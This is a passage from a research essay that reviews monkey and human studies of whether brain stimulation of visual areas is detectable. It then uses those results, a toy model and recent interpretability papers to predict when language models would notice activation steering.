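The first explanation fits the data better. A monkey that discovers that an odd feeling leads to a reward should improve suddenly, but Cicmil and Krug report no sudden improvement. The discovery should also help at the next site, where the monkey would only have to look for the same kind of feeling. And learning that a sensation is rewarded should not make faint visual stimuli harder to see, unless the monkey attends to the sensation at the expense of the visual stimuli. The second explanation therefore remains possible, because attention can also shift gradually and shift back. The small general benefit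 across V1 may well have come from learning that the sensation matters, even if most of the improvement came from better access.

How we read the motion experiments depends on which explanation is right. If the monkeys had no access to the signal, they could not have known that the current was on. But if they only lacked a reason to care, they may have felt something on every stimulated trial, and we could conclude very little from the fact that their choices showed no sign of it.

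Stimulation can become harder to detect when the same site is used too often. When Cone and colleagues repeatedly stimulated one V1 site, its threshold rose by an average of 3.8% per 1,000 trials and recovered only partly overnight. With freshly inserted electrodes, a second measurement gave a threshold about 7% higher than the first. Thresholds mostly stayed stable at four sites that Cone and colleagues stimulated on only 100 trials a day. Ni and Maunsell avoided the problem by moving the electrode regularly. The cause is unknown, but the neurons may adapt to the current, or chemical reactions may take place at the metal surface. A rising threshold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the monkey has become worse at the task in general.

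### Why V1 needs less training

Histed, Ni and Maunsell (2013) reviewed detection experiments across the cortex. Subjects can usually detect stimulation of the primary sensory areas, such as V1, without much practice. They generally need extensive practice to detect stimulation of most other areas, but they can learn to detect it anywhere in the cortex. Histed et al. conclude that some patterns of cortical activity cannot readily guide behaviour at first, but that the adult brain can learn to use them.

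Cicmil and Krug suggest that the wiring within each area is among the reasons V1 has an advantage. In V1, directly connected clusters of neurons are mostly less than 4.5 millimetres apart, so a current excites cells that serve neighbouring points in the visual field. In higher areas, connected clusters can be more than 10 millimetres apart, and each millimetre of cortex often covers more of the visual field. The same current would produce sparse, scattered activity there instead of a concentrated spot. The current may also fail to spread, or mainly inhibit other neurons.

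V1 also connects strongly with structures below the cortex. Thresholds in V1 are lowest in the two deepest of its six layers. Cells in the deepest layer send fibres to the visual thalamus, which sends fibres back to V1, and this loop may amplify the signal without spreading it over the visual field. Without specific training, monkeys can detect stimulation of the visual thalamus at about 40 microamperes.

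The animals' earlier training may matter as much as the anatomy. Monkeys in these experiments have usually spent weeks reporting spots of light, and stimulation of V1 probably looks somewhat like one. In Cone and colleagues' laboratory, some monkeys transferred immediately from reporting the white spot to reporting the current, and all did within a few days. So when stimulation is described as "detectable without training", it may often be similar enough to something the animal has already learned to report.

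Detection also depends on which cells the researchers stimulate. In *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz (2020) used light to excite only inhibitory neurons in V1, which reduces the activity of surrounding cells. In one task, a target appeared on some trials in the part of the visual field that these neurons served, and the monkeys earned a reward for looking at it. A monkey that sensed the light but saw no target could have earned more by looking there anyway. The monkeys rarely did, which suggests they either couldn't detect the light or couldn't use it to direct their eyes.

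*Multi-area recordings and optogenetics in the awake, behaving marmoset* describes a similar difficulty outside V1. Light on V6, a higher visual area, did not on its own significantly change how often the animal responded with an eye movement, though the result was close to significance (p = 0.052). The light had a clear effect when combined with a faint visual stimulus. But it may have made that stimulus more visible, just as the current in MT strengthened the motion of the dots, so this isn't evidence that the animal detected the light itself.

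### A monkey that reported stimulation on the first day

In an optogenetic experiment by Ortiz-Rios and colleagues, one monkey quickly transferred its reports from real stimuli to stimulation of V1. It had practised only on trials with white discs and on empty trials, until it was right more than 80% of the time on both. The researchers then added trials in which they shone light on its V1. The monkey began answering "present" on these trials on the first day, and its overall accuracy on them was 86%. It also answered "present" on about 20% of trials with neither a disc nor light.

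The monkey's average d′ for the light was about 1.3, about the same as for a disc less than 10% brighter than the background. (Hits of 86% with 20% false alarms would give a d′ of 1.9, so the monkey's d′ was probably lower in some sessions.) It also responded about as quickly to the light as to a faint disc, and its pupils narrowed by about the same amount.

The monkey's eye movements are consistent with this. It usually glanced at the disc before looking at the answer target when the disc was bright, but went straight to the target when the disc was faint. On trials with light, it mostly went straight to the target too. This is weaker evidence, though, because a spot produced by stimulating V1 moves with the eyes, and the monkey could not have looked directly at it however bright it was.

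Two monkeys in *Long-term all-optical interrogation of cortical neurons in awake-behaving nonhuman primates* took longer to start responding when the researchers switched from visual stimuli to light on V1, but each first detected the light in fewer than 30 trials. The delay may mean that the light did not look quite like the visual stimuli, and that the monkeys first had to extend what they had learned to a new sensation. If so, they were learning that a sensation matters, which took dozens of trials, whereas the fall in thresholds that Ni and Maunsell measured took thousands.

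Cicmil and Krug know of only one experiment that directly investigated what stimulation of V1 looks like to a monkey. Peter Schiller and colleagues trained monkeys to look at whichever of two spots was larger or had higher contrast. They then replaced one of the spots with electrical stimulation of V1, and varied the contrast and colour of the background until the monkeys' choices suggested that the electrically produced spot had disappeared. They concluded that this spot was small, darker than the background and weakly coloured, which is hard to reconcile with what human patients report.

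### What people report

Most people who have reported on stimulation of their visual cortex are epilepsy patients having their brains mapped before surgery or blind volunteers testing an implant. Stimulation of V1 usually makes them see a phosphene, a small spot of light that one of them described as "like a star in the sky". It appears at the point in the visual field that corresponds to the stimulated site in V1, and it moves when they move their eyes.

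A few phosphenes were elongated, "like half a matchstick at arm's length". Some people saw no colour, while others saw vivid reds, blues or greens, or "unreal" colours that seemed "from another world". Electrodes on the surface of the brain need 1 to 5 milliamperes to produce a phosphene. Fine electrodes inside the cortex need 10 to 100 times less current, and thresholds can settle below 50 microamperes, which is about where the thresholds of Ni and Maunsell's monkeys started.

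People are less likely to notice anything when researchers stimulate areas beyond V1 and its neighbours. Murphey and Maunsell (2009), in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, found that the probability of detection varied with the area's position in the visual hierarchy. What patients see sometimes matches what the site responds to. One patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a colour-selective site, and later recordings showed that the site responded most to blue-purple. *Oculomotor feature discrimination is cortically mediated* describes patients who saw flashes, simple shapes and shapeless blobs, but also faces, animals and entire scenes.

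Stimulating face-selective areas has produced different results in different studies. In one study that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites either caused hallucinations related to faces or briefly disrupted the patient's ability to name familiar faces. In another, stimulation over a well-known face area produced either nothing or a plain phosphene. Pulse rate may partly explain the difference, since earlier studies, including those that reported complex images, generally used 50 pulses a second, while the later ones that found only phosphenes used 200. Unlike a hallucination, a failure to name a face shows only that the current changed the patient's behaviour, and the patient need not have felt anything.

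The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes a much larger survey in Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*. A team led by Josef Parvizi at Stanford University stimulated more than 1,500 sites across the cortex in 67 people with epilepsy. More than half of the sites produced no sensation. Between half and two-thirds of the electrodes over visual and touch areas produced a sensation, compared with at most a fifth of those over parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning. Some patients saw distorted faces, and others felt fear, amusement or the will to persevere against an unknown challenge. The patients felt nothing when the researchers only pretended to stimulate, so they were not just reporting what they expected to feel.

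Patients reported nothing at the silent sites even though the stimulation was strong. Each electrode covered 6 to 10 square millimetres and delivered up to 10 milliamperes, enough to affect a million or more neurons. But these patients hadn't practised for thousands of trials, and the monkeys' results suggest that with practice they might have learned to detect stimulation at many of these sites.

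### A strange sensation and knowledge of its cause

A patient who sees a colour "from another world" has detected something and described its content, but this doesn't show that the patient can tell from the sensation alone that an electrode caused it. Patients know that they have electrodes in their heads and that someone is about to switch on a current, so they naturally attribute anything odd to the current. A phosphene moves with the eyes, which suggests that it isn't an object in the room. But that doesn't identify an electrode as the cause, because the afterimage of a bright lamp also moves with the eyes.

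Monkeys have no such background knowledge. *Detection of Optogenetic Stimulation in Somatosensory Cortex by Non-Human Primates* reports that when researchers shone light on the hand area of two monkeys' touch cortex, the monkeys quickly brought the hand up to the face to examine it, rubbed their fingers or palm, or shook the hand. The researchers had not expected this and only observed it informally, but it suggests that the monkeys noticed a sensation and looked for its cause in the hand. They detected the stimulation and may have found it strange, but gave no sign that they could tell it from a touch or an irritation of the skin.

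People can also learn to use a strange sensation as ordinary information about the world. Orion, an experimental implant for blind people, turns images from a small camera into pulses at 60 electrodes on the visual cortex. One user described seeing flickers of light move around and "figuring out that they mean something". With practice, users can find a doorway or cross a street safely. They know from their doctors that the implant produces the flickers, but they can still use them to locate real objects.

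None of the monkey detection tasks tested source discrimination, because none of them rewarded one response to stimulation and another to a real spot. A proper test would need a real spot that matched the effect of the current as closely as possible in position, size and brightness. The monkey would only need to find a usable difference between the two, without knowing what an electrode is. The trade-off that Ni and Maunsell found suggests that stimulation and a real spot produce different activity in V1, although a monkey might not be able to learn to tell them apart.

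## Stimulating the object area while a monkey looks at images

Arash Afraz's laboratory at the US National Institute of Mental Health trains monkeys to report stimulation of IT while they look at pictures. In some of its experiments, the monkeys must distinguish light shone on their cortex from a change in the picture, which comes closer to testing source discrimination than the earlier detection tasks did.

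Afraz turned to detection because of a puzzling result, described in *Behavioral optogenetics in nonhuman primates; a psychological perspective* (Afraz, 2023). An earlier experiment used light to silence face-selective neurons in IT while monkeys judged whether faces were male or female. The light removed about a third of the spikes that the faces would have caused, but the monkeys' accuracy fell by only about 2%. Perhaps they barely perceived the disturbance, or perhaps they perceived a large disturbance that hardly affected this judgement. When the laboratory later rewarded monkeys for detecting light in IT, at comparable light levels, they were right more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier light silenced neurons and the later light excited them, but it suggests that an intervention's effect on one judgement is a poor guide to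 how noticeable it is.

### The same light with different pictures

*Image-dependence of the detectability of optogenetic stimulation in macaque inferotemporal cortex* (Azadi, Bohn and colleagues, 2023) found that monkeys' ability to detect the stimulation depends heavily on the image they are viewing and is worst when the screen is blank.

The laboratory places a 5-millimetre-square array of LEDs on a patch of IT that a virus has made sensitive to light. Each LED excites about a cubic millimetre of cortex. The monkey keeps its eyes on a picture for about a second, and on a random half of the trials an LED lights up for 200 milliseconds midway through. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report whether its cortex was stimulated. Each picture appears equally often with and without light, so the monkey can't work out the answer from the picture.

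The monkeys learned this quickly. The researchers had to run the LEDs at 1% to 4% of their maximum power to keep performance below ceiling. The monkeys could not detect light from a second array on the opposite hemisphere, which had not been injected with the virus, so they were probably not responding to the LEDs' glow or warmth.

The monkeys consistently detected stimulation better with some pictures than with others, for example better while looking at a washing machine than at a gas mask. One explanation is that stimulation always adds the same thing to what the monkey sees, such as a small star, which stands out better against some pictures. Another is that stimulation distorts the picture. If it adds a star, fading the picture should make the star easier to see, but detection got worse when Azadi and colleagues reduced the pictures' contrast, colour and fine detail.

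In *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferior temporal cortex*, Lafer-Sousa, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test by shrinking the pictures instead of fading them. Two monkeys saw five objects each, at widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees, and a blank grey screen. They completed 1,493 and 1,004 trials. The correlation between picture size and d′ was 0.82 in one monkey and 0.60 in the other. On average, d′ rose with the square root of the size, so the fitted curve rises as much from a blank screen to a 1-degree picture as from 1 degree to 4. With the blank screen, one monkey performed better than chance, and the other's result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

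The spread of the monkeys' gaze did not change with picture size, which suggests that they were not holding their eyes more tightly on small pictures at the expense of the task. The researchers used the five pictures with which each monkey had done best in an earlier experiment, so the effect could be smaller for an average picture.

These results may partly explain why human patients often feel nothing when researchers stimulate areas beyond V1. Azadi and colleagues point out that patients with their eyes closed rarely notice such stimulation and never report anything complex. One patient had striking hallucinations during stimulation of a face-selective area, but only while looking at faces. But in another study, stimulation of face- and colour-selective sites caused hallucinations regardless of what the patient was looking at.

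### The opposite conjecture

Cicmil and Krug's 2015 argument about the motion experiments rests partly on the conjecture that picking out artificial stimulation among visually driven activity "may be much more difficult" than detecting it on its own. In IT, however, visual input makes stimulation easier to detect. The same review also suggests that, without suitable visual input, stimulation of a higher area might not spread beyond the local tissue, which fits the IT results better.

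The conjecture could still be right about MT, because the tasks differ. In the IT task, the picture stayed still and the light came on midway, so the monkey could compare the picture during stimulation with the picture just before and after. In the motion task, the dots changed constantly and the current was on for as long as they were visible, so the monkeys never saw the dots without stimulation. The current also added to the motion signal that the dots already supplied.

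Which area is stimulated may also matter. Neurons in IT respond to whole objects, so stimulating them may alter an object that the monkey is already seeing, but with a blank screen there is no object to alter. Stimulating V1 can produce a visible spot of light even without a picture. Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues (2022), in *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation*, found that stimulating V1 with light acts like a visual mask, making it harder for a monkey to see a target in the same place. Their monkeys had to detect the target and not the stimulation, but if masking also works in the other direction, a picture would make stimulation harder to detect in V1 and easier to detect in IT. Visual input also seemed to help in the marmoset experiment on V6.

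The difference between light and current probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the laboratory has since found that pictures also help monkeys detect electrical stimulation of IT. To test the role of the task, researchers could show a monkey steadily drifting dots and reward it for detecting a brief current applied to MT while they are moving. If the dots helped the monkey detect the current, the conjecture would be wrong for MT as well.

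### Why a picture helps

The laboratory's evidence on the mechanism comes from three conference abstracts, which give few details.

The first of these abstracts, *Behavioral detectability of electrical stimulation of inferior temporal neurons* (Azadi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), rules out an explanation based on neurons' limited firing range. A neuron can fire only so fast, so a picture that already drives it hard leaves less room for stimulation to add anything. If this limit determined how well stimulation could be detected, detection would be hardest with the pictures to which the site responds most. The researchers tested this in one monkey, using an array of electrodes that could both record and stimulate. The more strongly a picture drove the site, the better the monkey detected the current, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was also positive when they stimulated through several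 electrodes at once.

This leaves two main possibilities. Without a picture, stimulation may not make the neurons fire much, or it may make them fire as usual but the rest of the brain disregards the signal. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had suggested that the brain might disregard it because, when the screen is blank, most of the visual system is signalling that no object is there, whereas when an object is in view, the brain can attribute the extra activity to that object.

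Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2025), in the abstract *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex*, favoured the first possibility, because neural activity during stimulation was significantly lower without a picture. Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in the abstract *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, favoured the second. In one monkey, light raised the firing of IT neurons by similar amounts with and without a picture, but the researchers could identify 92% of stimulated trials from the recorded activity with a picture and only 74% without. They concluded that the signal has to cross a threshold later in the brain, and that stimulation alone is less likely to reach it.

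The two findings may be compatible. Suppose a site fires 30 spikes a second when the monkey sees a picture and 15 when the screen is blank, and stimulating it with light adds 15 in both cases. Activity during stimulation is then 45 with the picture and 30 without it. With a threshold of 40, only the signal with the picture would get through.

This threshold would have to act before the monkey weighs the evidence, so that weaker activity never reaches that stage. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that d′ was higher with a picture. A picture also raises activity on trials without stimulation, so if the threshold were the monkey's cut-off for answering "stimulated", a picture would raise hits and false alarms together and leave d′ unchanged. Karami and colleagues' monkey was also only watching the screen, so the 92% and 74% come from its neurons and not its answers.

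### Finding a picture that passes for stimulation

If stimulation distorts what a monkey sees, researchers should be able to reproduce the distortion by altering the image on the screen. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used two monkeys' mistakes to guide a search for such images.

Each trial started with a computer-generated seed image, shown for 400 milliseconds. An altered version replaced it for 150 milliseconds, and then the seed image returned for another 450. On a random half of the trials, an LED lit up on the monkey's IT during the same 150 milliseconds. The monkey got a drink for correctly reporting whether there was stimulation, and a wrong answer led to a delay of 3.5 seconds. The image changed on every trial, so the monkey had to look for the effect of the light and ignore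 changes on the screen.

The monkeys had already learned the task with unchanging pictures. When the researchers began altering the pictures, the false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 39.2% in one monkey and from 5.2% to 37.6% in the other. Both were now reporting stimulation when only the picture had changed. They missed no more real stimulations than before, so the task had not simply become harder. The monkeys may have mistaken the changes for stimulation because the two looked alike, or merely because both were sudden.

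Within a day, over a few hundred trials, the monkeys learned to tell stimulation from most changes on the screen. One was right on 90.2% of trials, with 8.3% false alarms, and the other on 89%, with 6.2%.

The search for a picture that they could not tell from stimulation then went as follows:

1. An image generator made 400 to 1,000 random alterations of each seed image by laying another picture over it and varying the content and transparency of the added layer.
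2. The monkeys saw each altered picture at least five times over several days, with and without stimulation.
3. A second program picked out the pictures that often caused false alarms on unstimulated trials without making the monkeys miss real stimulation.
4. It found the features these pictures had in common, and the generator made two to six new variants of each.
5. The monkeys saw the variants among many random alterations, and the cycle repeated, usually about five times, until a family of related pictures caused false alarms on at least 60% of at least 12 showings.

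The researchers call the best picture in the winning family a perceptogram. Each perceptogram took 30,000 to 50,000 trials over 14 to 20 working days. The researchers completed 32 searches at seven sites, using 15 seed images.

When shown a perceptogram without stimulation, the monkeys reported stimulation on an average of 70% of trials, compared with about 3% to 6% for random alterations. In the model behind d′, a rise from 4% to 70% corresponds to an increase in evidence of about 2.3 standard deviations. At the end of the monkeys' first day with changing pictures, their d′ for real stimulation was about 2.6 and 2.5. A perceptogram therefore gave them nearly as much evidence of stimulation as real stimulation did.

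The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high, because each perceptogram was the best scorer among many candidates and may have scored well partly by luck. But luck can't explain most of the score, because the best scores were significantly lower when the researchers distributed the false alarms at random in a simulation. They also repeated the whole search once in each monkey, with the same seed image, site and light level, and arrived at a similar picture.

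### What the answer "stimulated" tracks

Perceptograms also made the monkeys answer "stimulated" slightly more often when the light really was on. Two other results make it unlikely that perceptograms raised both hits and false alarms simply by making the monkeys readier to say yes, without looking like stimulation. When the researchers increased the light, the search produced more strongly distorted pictures, as expected if the monkeys were comparing the pictures with what they saw during stimulation. Very large random alterations also caused fewer false alarms than moderate ones, so the monkeys weren't just responding to how much the picture changed.

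The match depended on which image the monkey saw before and after the altered one. When the researchers flashed an altered version of one seed image between two views of a different seed image, false alarms fell to 0% in one monkey and 2% in the other, while hits stayed at 98% and 100%. The monkeys had apparently learned to look for a particular change from the seed image, so they could easily dismiss a complete change of object.

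In a later conference abstract, *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferotemporal cortex*, Shahbazi, Azadi and Afraz (2024) connect the perceptograms to the earlier finding that some pictures make stimulation easier to detect. The better two monkeys detected stimulation with a seed image, the more distorted its perceptogram was, with a correlation of 0.71.

So when these monkeys answer "stimulated", they are mostly reporting a visual event, and a picture on the screen can produce a very similar one. Afraz argues against the alternative that the monkeys' brains learned to read the stimulated neurons directly, without any change in what the monkeys saw. If they had, the picture should have mattered less as the monkeys practised, but its influence stayed the same over many months. The monkeys were not fooled on 30% of perceptogram trials. Stimulation may cause a sensation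 that no flat picture can reproduce, or the image generator may not have produced a close enough match.

The perceptograms are also relevant to identification, because they show something of what stimulation looks like to a monkey. Some resemble ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog sticking out its tongue. But an image-recognition program rated only 3 of 20 as natural, and most contain distortions that no real object would show. By the program's measure, the objects that stimulation seemed to add varied as much within a site as between sites, which suggests that a site in IT does not always contribute the same feature.

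That conclusion may not hold everywhere in IT. The abstract *Perceptography of face neurons* (Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used electrical stimulation and recorded from the stimulated neurons. Stimulating a face patch made faces emerge in the perceptograms whether the seed image was a face or an object, but only on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Stimulating outside the patch did not add faces to objects. Some sites therefore seem to contribute a consistent kind of content, at least where neurons with similar preferences sit together.

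Stimulation was foreign to these monkeys, as the term is defined here, when the alternative was a random change in the picture, but much less so when the alternative was a perceptogram. With enough practice, the monkeys might have learned to tell perceptograms from stimulation too. The researchers deliberately prevented this by keeping random alterations at 50% to 80% of the pictures even late in a search, because frequent perceptograms might have undone the monkeys' training. A stricter test would present a finished perceptogram on half the trials and stimulation with an unaltered seed image on the other half, and reward the monkey for telling them apart over thousands of trials.

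## What the monkey results predict for language models

A current of 10 microamperes in MT can bias a monkey's judgement of motion without any sign that the animal notices, yet a trained monkey can detect a current of about that size. Both results make sense if the process that judges motion and the process that would report stimulation depend on different aspects of the same neural activity. A toy model with invented numbers makes this idea precise and shows what it would imply for steering. It does not describe how a brain or a transformer works.

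### A toy model with two readings

Let h be the internal state of the system, such as the firing rates of a set of neurons or the residual stream at one layer. A choice between two options depends on the dot product w·h, where w is a fixed vector. A high value favours one option and a low value favours the other. A detector depends on u·h, where u is a different vector, and a high value counts as evidence that something is unusual. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to h, which changes w·h by α(w·v) and u·h by α(u·v).

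Each reading also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A language model has no neural noise, but its activations vary from prompt to prompt, which has a similar effect.

Suppose that v has length 1, α = 1, w·v = 0.8 and u·v = 0.1. Without steering, the system picks each option half the time. With steering,

P(favoured option) = Φ(0.8) = 79%

P(correct interval) = Φ(0.1/√2) = 53%

Φ is the inverse of the function z used to calculate d′, so it converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The second line is for a two-interval test, and the √2 appears because the subject compares two noisy readings. Steering therefore changes the choice on 29 of every 100 trials, while detection stays close to chance. The detector is no noisier than the choice reading, but v has only a small component along the detector's direction.

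A small u·v is a reasonable starting assumption, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. An activation vector in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, so two random vectors of length 1 in that space typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. Steering vectors and detectors are not random, but nothing in ordinary text would train a model to develop a detector that lines up with steering vectors, just as nothing in a monkey's life before the experiment would train it to detect electrodes.

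Suppose training adds 0.7v to u. This raises u·v from 0.1 to 0.8, and two-interval detection rises to 71%. If u was perpendicular to w before training, u·w is now 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the detector also responds to whatever drives the choice. The table shows how the detector responds in five cases.

| Case | Shift in detector reading | How often the subject picks this interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 1, before training | 0.1 | 53% |
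| Steering with α = 10, before training | 1.0 | 76% |
| Steering with α = 1, after training | 0.8 | 71% |
| A different vector with α = 1, after the same training | 0.275 | 58% |
| No steering, but an ordinary input moves the state by 1 along w, after training | 0.56 | 65% |

The different vector in the fourth row has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the trained vector and also shifted the detector by 0.1 before training. In the last row, picking the interval is a mistake.

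### Six predictions

The monkey studies do not discuss language models, so all six predictions are extrapolations. The evidence supports some of them much better than others.

1. Moderate steering along a direction that the model is using will bias its output without the model reporting anything. In monkeys, 5 to 10 microamperes in MT shifted both choices and confidence much as real motion did. This is the toy model's starting case, with w·v large and u·v small. The monkey evidence is weaker than it looks, because the animals had no way to report the current.

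2. Strong steering will disrupt performance and become noticeable. In monkeys, 75 to 80 microamperes in MT made motion judgements worse, and at 75 the animal also opted out more often. The toy model explains why stronger steering is easier to detect, but not why performance suffers, since a larger α only makes the favoured option more certain. In MT a larger current probably does harm by reaching columns with other preferred directions, so in effect v changes direction as the current grows. A steering vector keeps its direction at any strength. Strong steering must therefore disrupt a language model for some other reason.

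3. Training will make weak steering detectable, but the skill will transfer incompletely to other vectors. In monkeys, practice lowered the V1 threshold from about 50 to about 5 microamperes, and only a little of the gain carried over to new sites. The toy model adds that transfer should depend on how similar the new vector is to the trained ones. The monkey experiments did not test this addition.

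4. A model trained to detect steering will mistake some ordinary inputs for it, namely those that produce a similar state. In monkeys, specially altered pictures passed for stimulation of IT on 70% of trials. In the toy model this error is a by-product of training, because a detector that lines up with v also lines up with whatever else moves the state in that direction.

5. Detection of the same steering vector will vary with context. In monkeys, the same light in IT was easier to detect with some pictures than with others, and hardest with a blank screen. The toy model predicts no such effect, since α(u·v) is the same whatever h is, so the prediction rests on the monkeys alone. It is also vague, because almost any difference between prompts would confirm it. A sharper version would be that a model detects an injection more easily when the text gives the vector something to distort than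 when the context is nearly empty. The conjecture of Cicmil and Krug that visual activity hides a current in MT points the other way.

6. Learning to detect steering will not by itself cancel its effect. The monkey experiments leave this question open. In the test that Cicmil and Krug proposed, a monkey trained to detect current at an MT site would either correct for it or remain biased. In their simulation of the second outcome, the curves with and without current also become flatter, because learning to detect the current has made the animal worse at seeing motion. The toy model favours a bias that remains. Training changes u and leaves w alone, so the choice stays at 79%. To cancel the bias, the system would also need a route from the detector to the choice, and some estimate of how large the bias is and which way it goes.

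The last prediction is the most useful for telling theories apart, and it is easier to test in a language model than in a monkey. Researchers can measure how much a vector biases a model during an unrelated task, train the model to detect that vector, and then measure the bias again with the vector at the same strength.

### Natural and unnatural patterns of activity

To explain why strong steering would disrupt a model, we need to know which states the system normally enters, which the toy model leaves out. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) represent the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. During a task, the point visits only a small part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold, because the neurons' inputs and connections constrain them to vary together. For example, if two neurons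 always fire at similar rates, their natural states lie near a diagonal line. Raising both rates equally moves the point along the line (an on-manifold perturbation), while raising only one moves it off the line (an off-manifold perturbation).

Stimulating a column in MT stays fairly close to natural activity in this scheme. The column's neurons normally rise and fall together, so even a crude current that raises them all resembles the effect of real motion. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that stimulating V1 is less natural, because people report unfamiliar phosphenes. This contrast fits the first prediction well, but if our only evidence that V1 stimulation is unnatural is that people find it strange, its unnaturalness can't also explain why they notice it. Shahbazi and colleagues make a similar inference about IT. Because most of the pictures that passed for stimulation looked unnatural, they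 conclude that disturbing about a cubic millimetre of IT usually pushes activity off its natural manifold. To establish independently that the activity is unnatural, researchers would have to compare recordings of many neurons with and without stimulation.

The activity that current produces in MT isn't fully natural either. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that a perturbation can look natural within one group of neurons and unnatural once we include others. When a current raises activity in an MT column, the V1 neurons that normally drive the column have not signalled any motion. Fetsch and colleagues say that microstimulation induces a pattern quite different from the one vision produces, and they thought it might fail to engage the networks that compute confidence. But their monkeys' confidence changed much as it did with real motion. An unnatural pattern can therefore have an ordinary effect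 if the processes that use it respond only to its natural part.

For artificial networks, researchers can state this condition exactly. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of altering activations, including one that adds the average difference between two groups of activations, much as steering does. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. To see how easily this can happen, suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, which is outside the circle even though each coordinate occurs in a natural state.

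Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it lies in a direction that the later computation ignores. If a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so no detector that works from that product could detect v, however unnatural it is. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the network may then give the answer a researcher expects for the wrong reason. Such a pathway could also make steering detectable, although Grant and colleagues do not discuss this.

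An experiment by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, shows what a pathway of this kind might look like. They added artificial units to four language models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each unit computed

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and becomes active only when an intervention pushes the state beyond its usual range in direction u. Liu and Chen used the units to influence the models' answers to grammar questions. Connected to the answer "yes, something is unusual" instead, the same unit would detect some interventions without a single false alarm on those prompts, which the linear detector in the toy model cannot do.

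An intervention's distance from natural activity was a poor guide to whether it worked through the added units. Liu and Chen took the interventions that had produced the intended answer and measured how far each altered state was from the nearest natural one. They then compared pairs in which one intervention depended on the added units and the other did not. On a task about gendered pronouns, the one that depended on them was farther from natural states in 21% to 46% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Interventions that used the unnatural pathway were therefore, if anything, closer to natural states. If the same holds for detection, researchers cannot predict from this distance alone whether a model will detect an intervention.

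In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units leaving their normal range. This fits the prediction that moderate steering works through ordinary processing, but the check can miss combinations of units that are unnatural only together. In the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on one task depended on activity outside the normal range when Liu and Chen forced the search for interventions away from the direction that normally carried the answer.

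### How unnatural is a steering vector?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost certainly moves it into a gap between them. Even if the vector is chosen so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one token, the two states will almost certainly differ at the next.

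The prediction that a model will mistake some ordinary inputs for steering can still hold, even though the theorem rules out an input that produces exactly the same state, because the mistake doesn't require an exact match. In the toy model, infinitely many states share the same u·h, and a detector gives the same reading for all of them. The pictures that fooled the IT monkeys probably didn't reproduce every neuron's firing either. The theorem also applies to vectors too small to have any practical effect, so it doesn't show that steered states are far from natural ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

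In experiments on three small models, researchers searched token by token for the natural activations closest to the steered ones. The search usually recovered the original prompt, even when steering was strong, but the steered state was still quite far from any natural one. This suggests that steering leaves the prompt's content recognisable and adds something that changing a few words would not.

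The addition can be large at the strengths researchers typically use. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have the intended effect. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the activation by 45 degrees. Steering with a moderate effect on the output may therefore disturb a model more than a current of 10 microamperes in one column disturbs MT. If so, the prediction that models won't report moderate steering may hold only for weaker steering than researchers usually apply.

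Luo and colleagues trained a second network on a billion natural activations from a Llama model, and used it to move steered activations back towards the natural range. The steered model then wrote more fluently while expressing the intended concept just as strongly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a related remedy. Suppose a model represents the days of the week around a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there is no day, but a path around the edge passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiments, steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations gave outputs closer to natural ones than steering in a straight line.

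Strong steering therefore plausibly disrupts a model because it pushes activations out of their natural range, and the improvement in fluency supports this. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds the same idea into its mathematics, but as an assumption rather than a finding. There is less evidence that models notice steering because it is unnatural. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues replaced a concept vector with random noise of the same size, which is surely unnatural, yet the model became hardly any more likely to report an injection. A better test would compare ordinary steering with steering that has been moved back towards the natural range, at strengths that affect the output equally. If models detect unnaturalness itself, they should detect the corrected version less often.

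### Where the comparison breaks down

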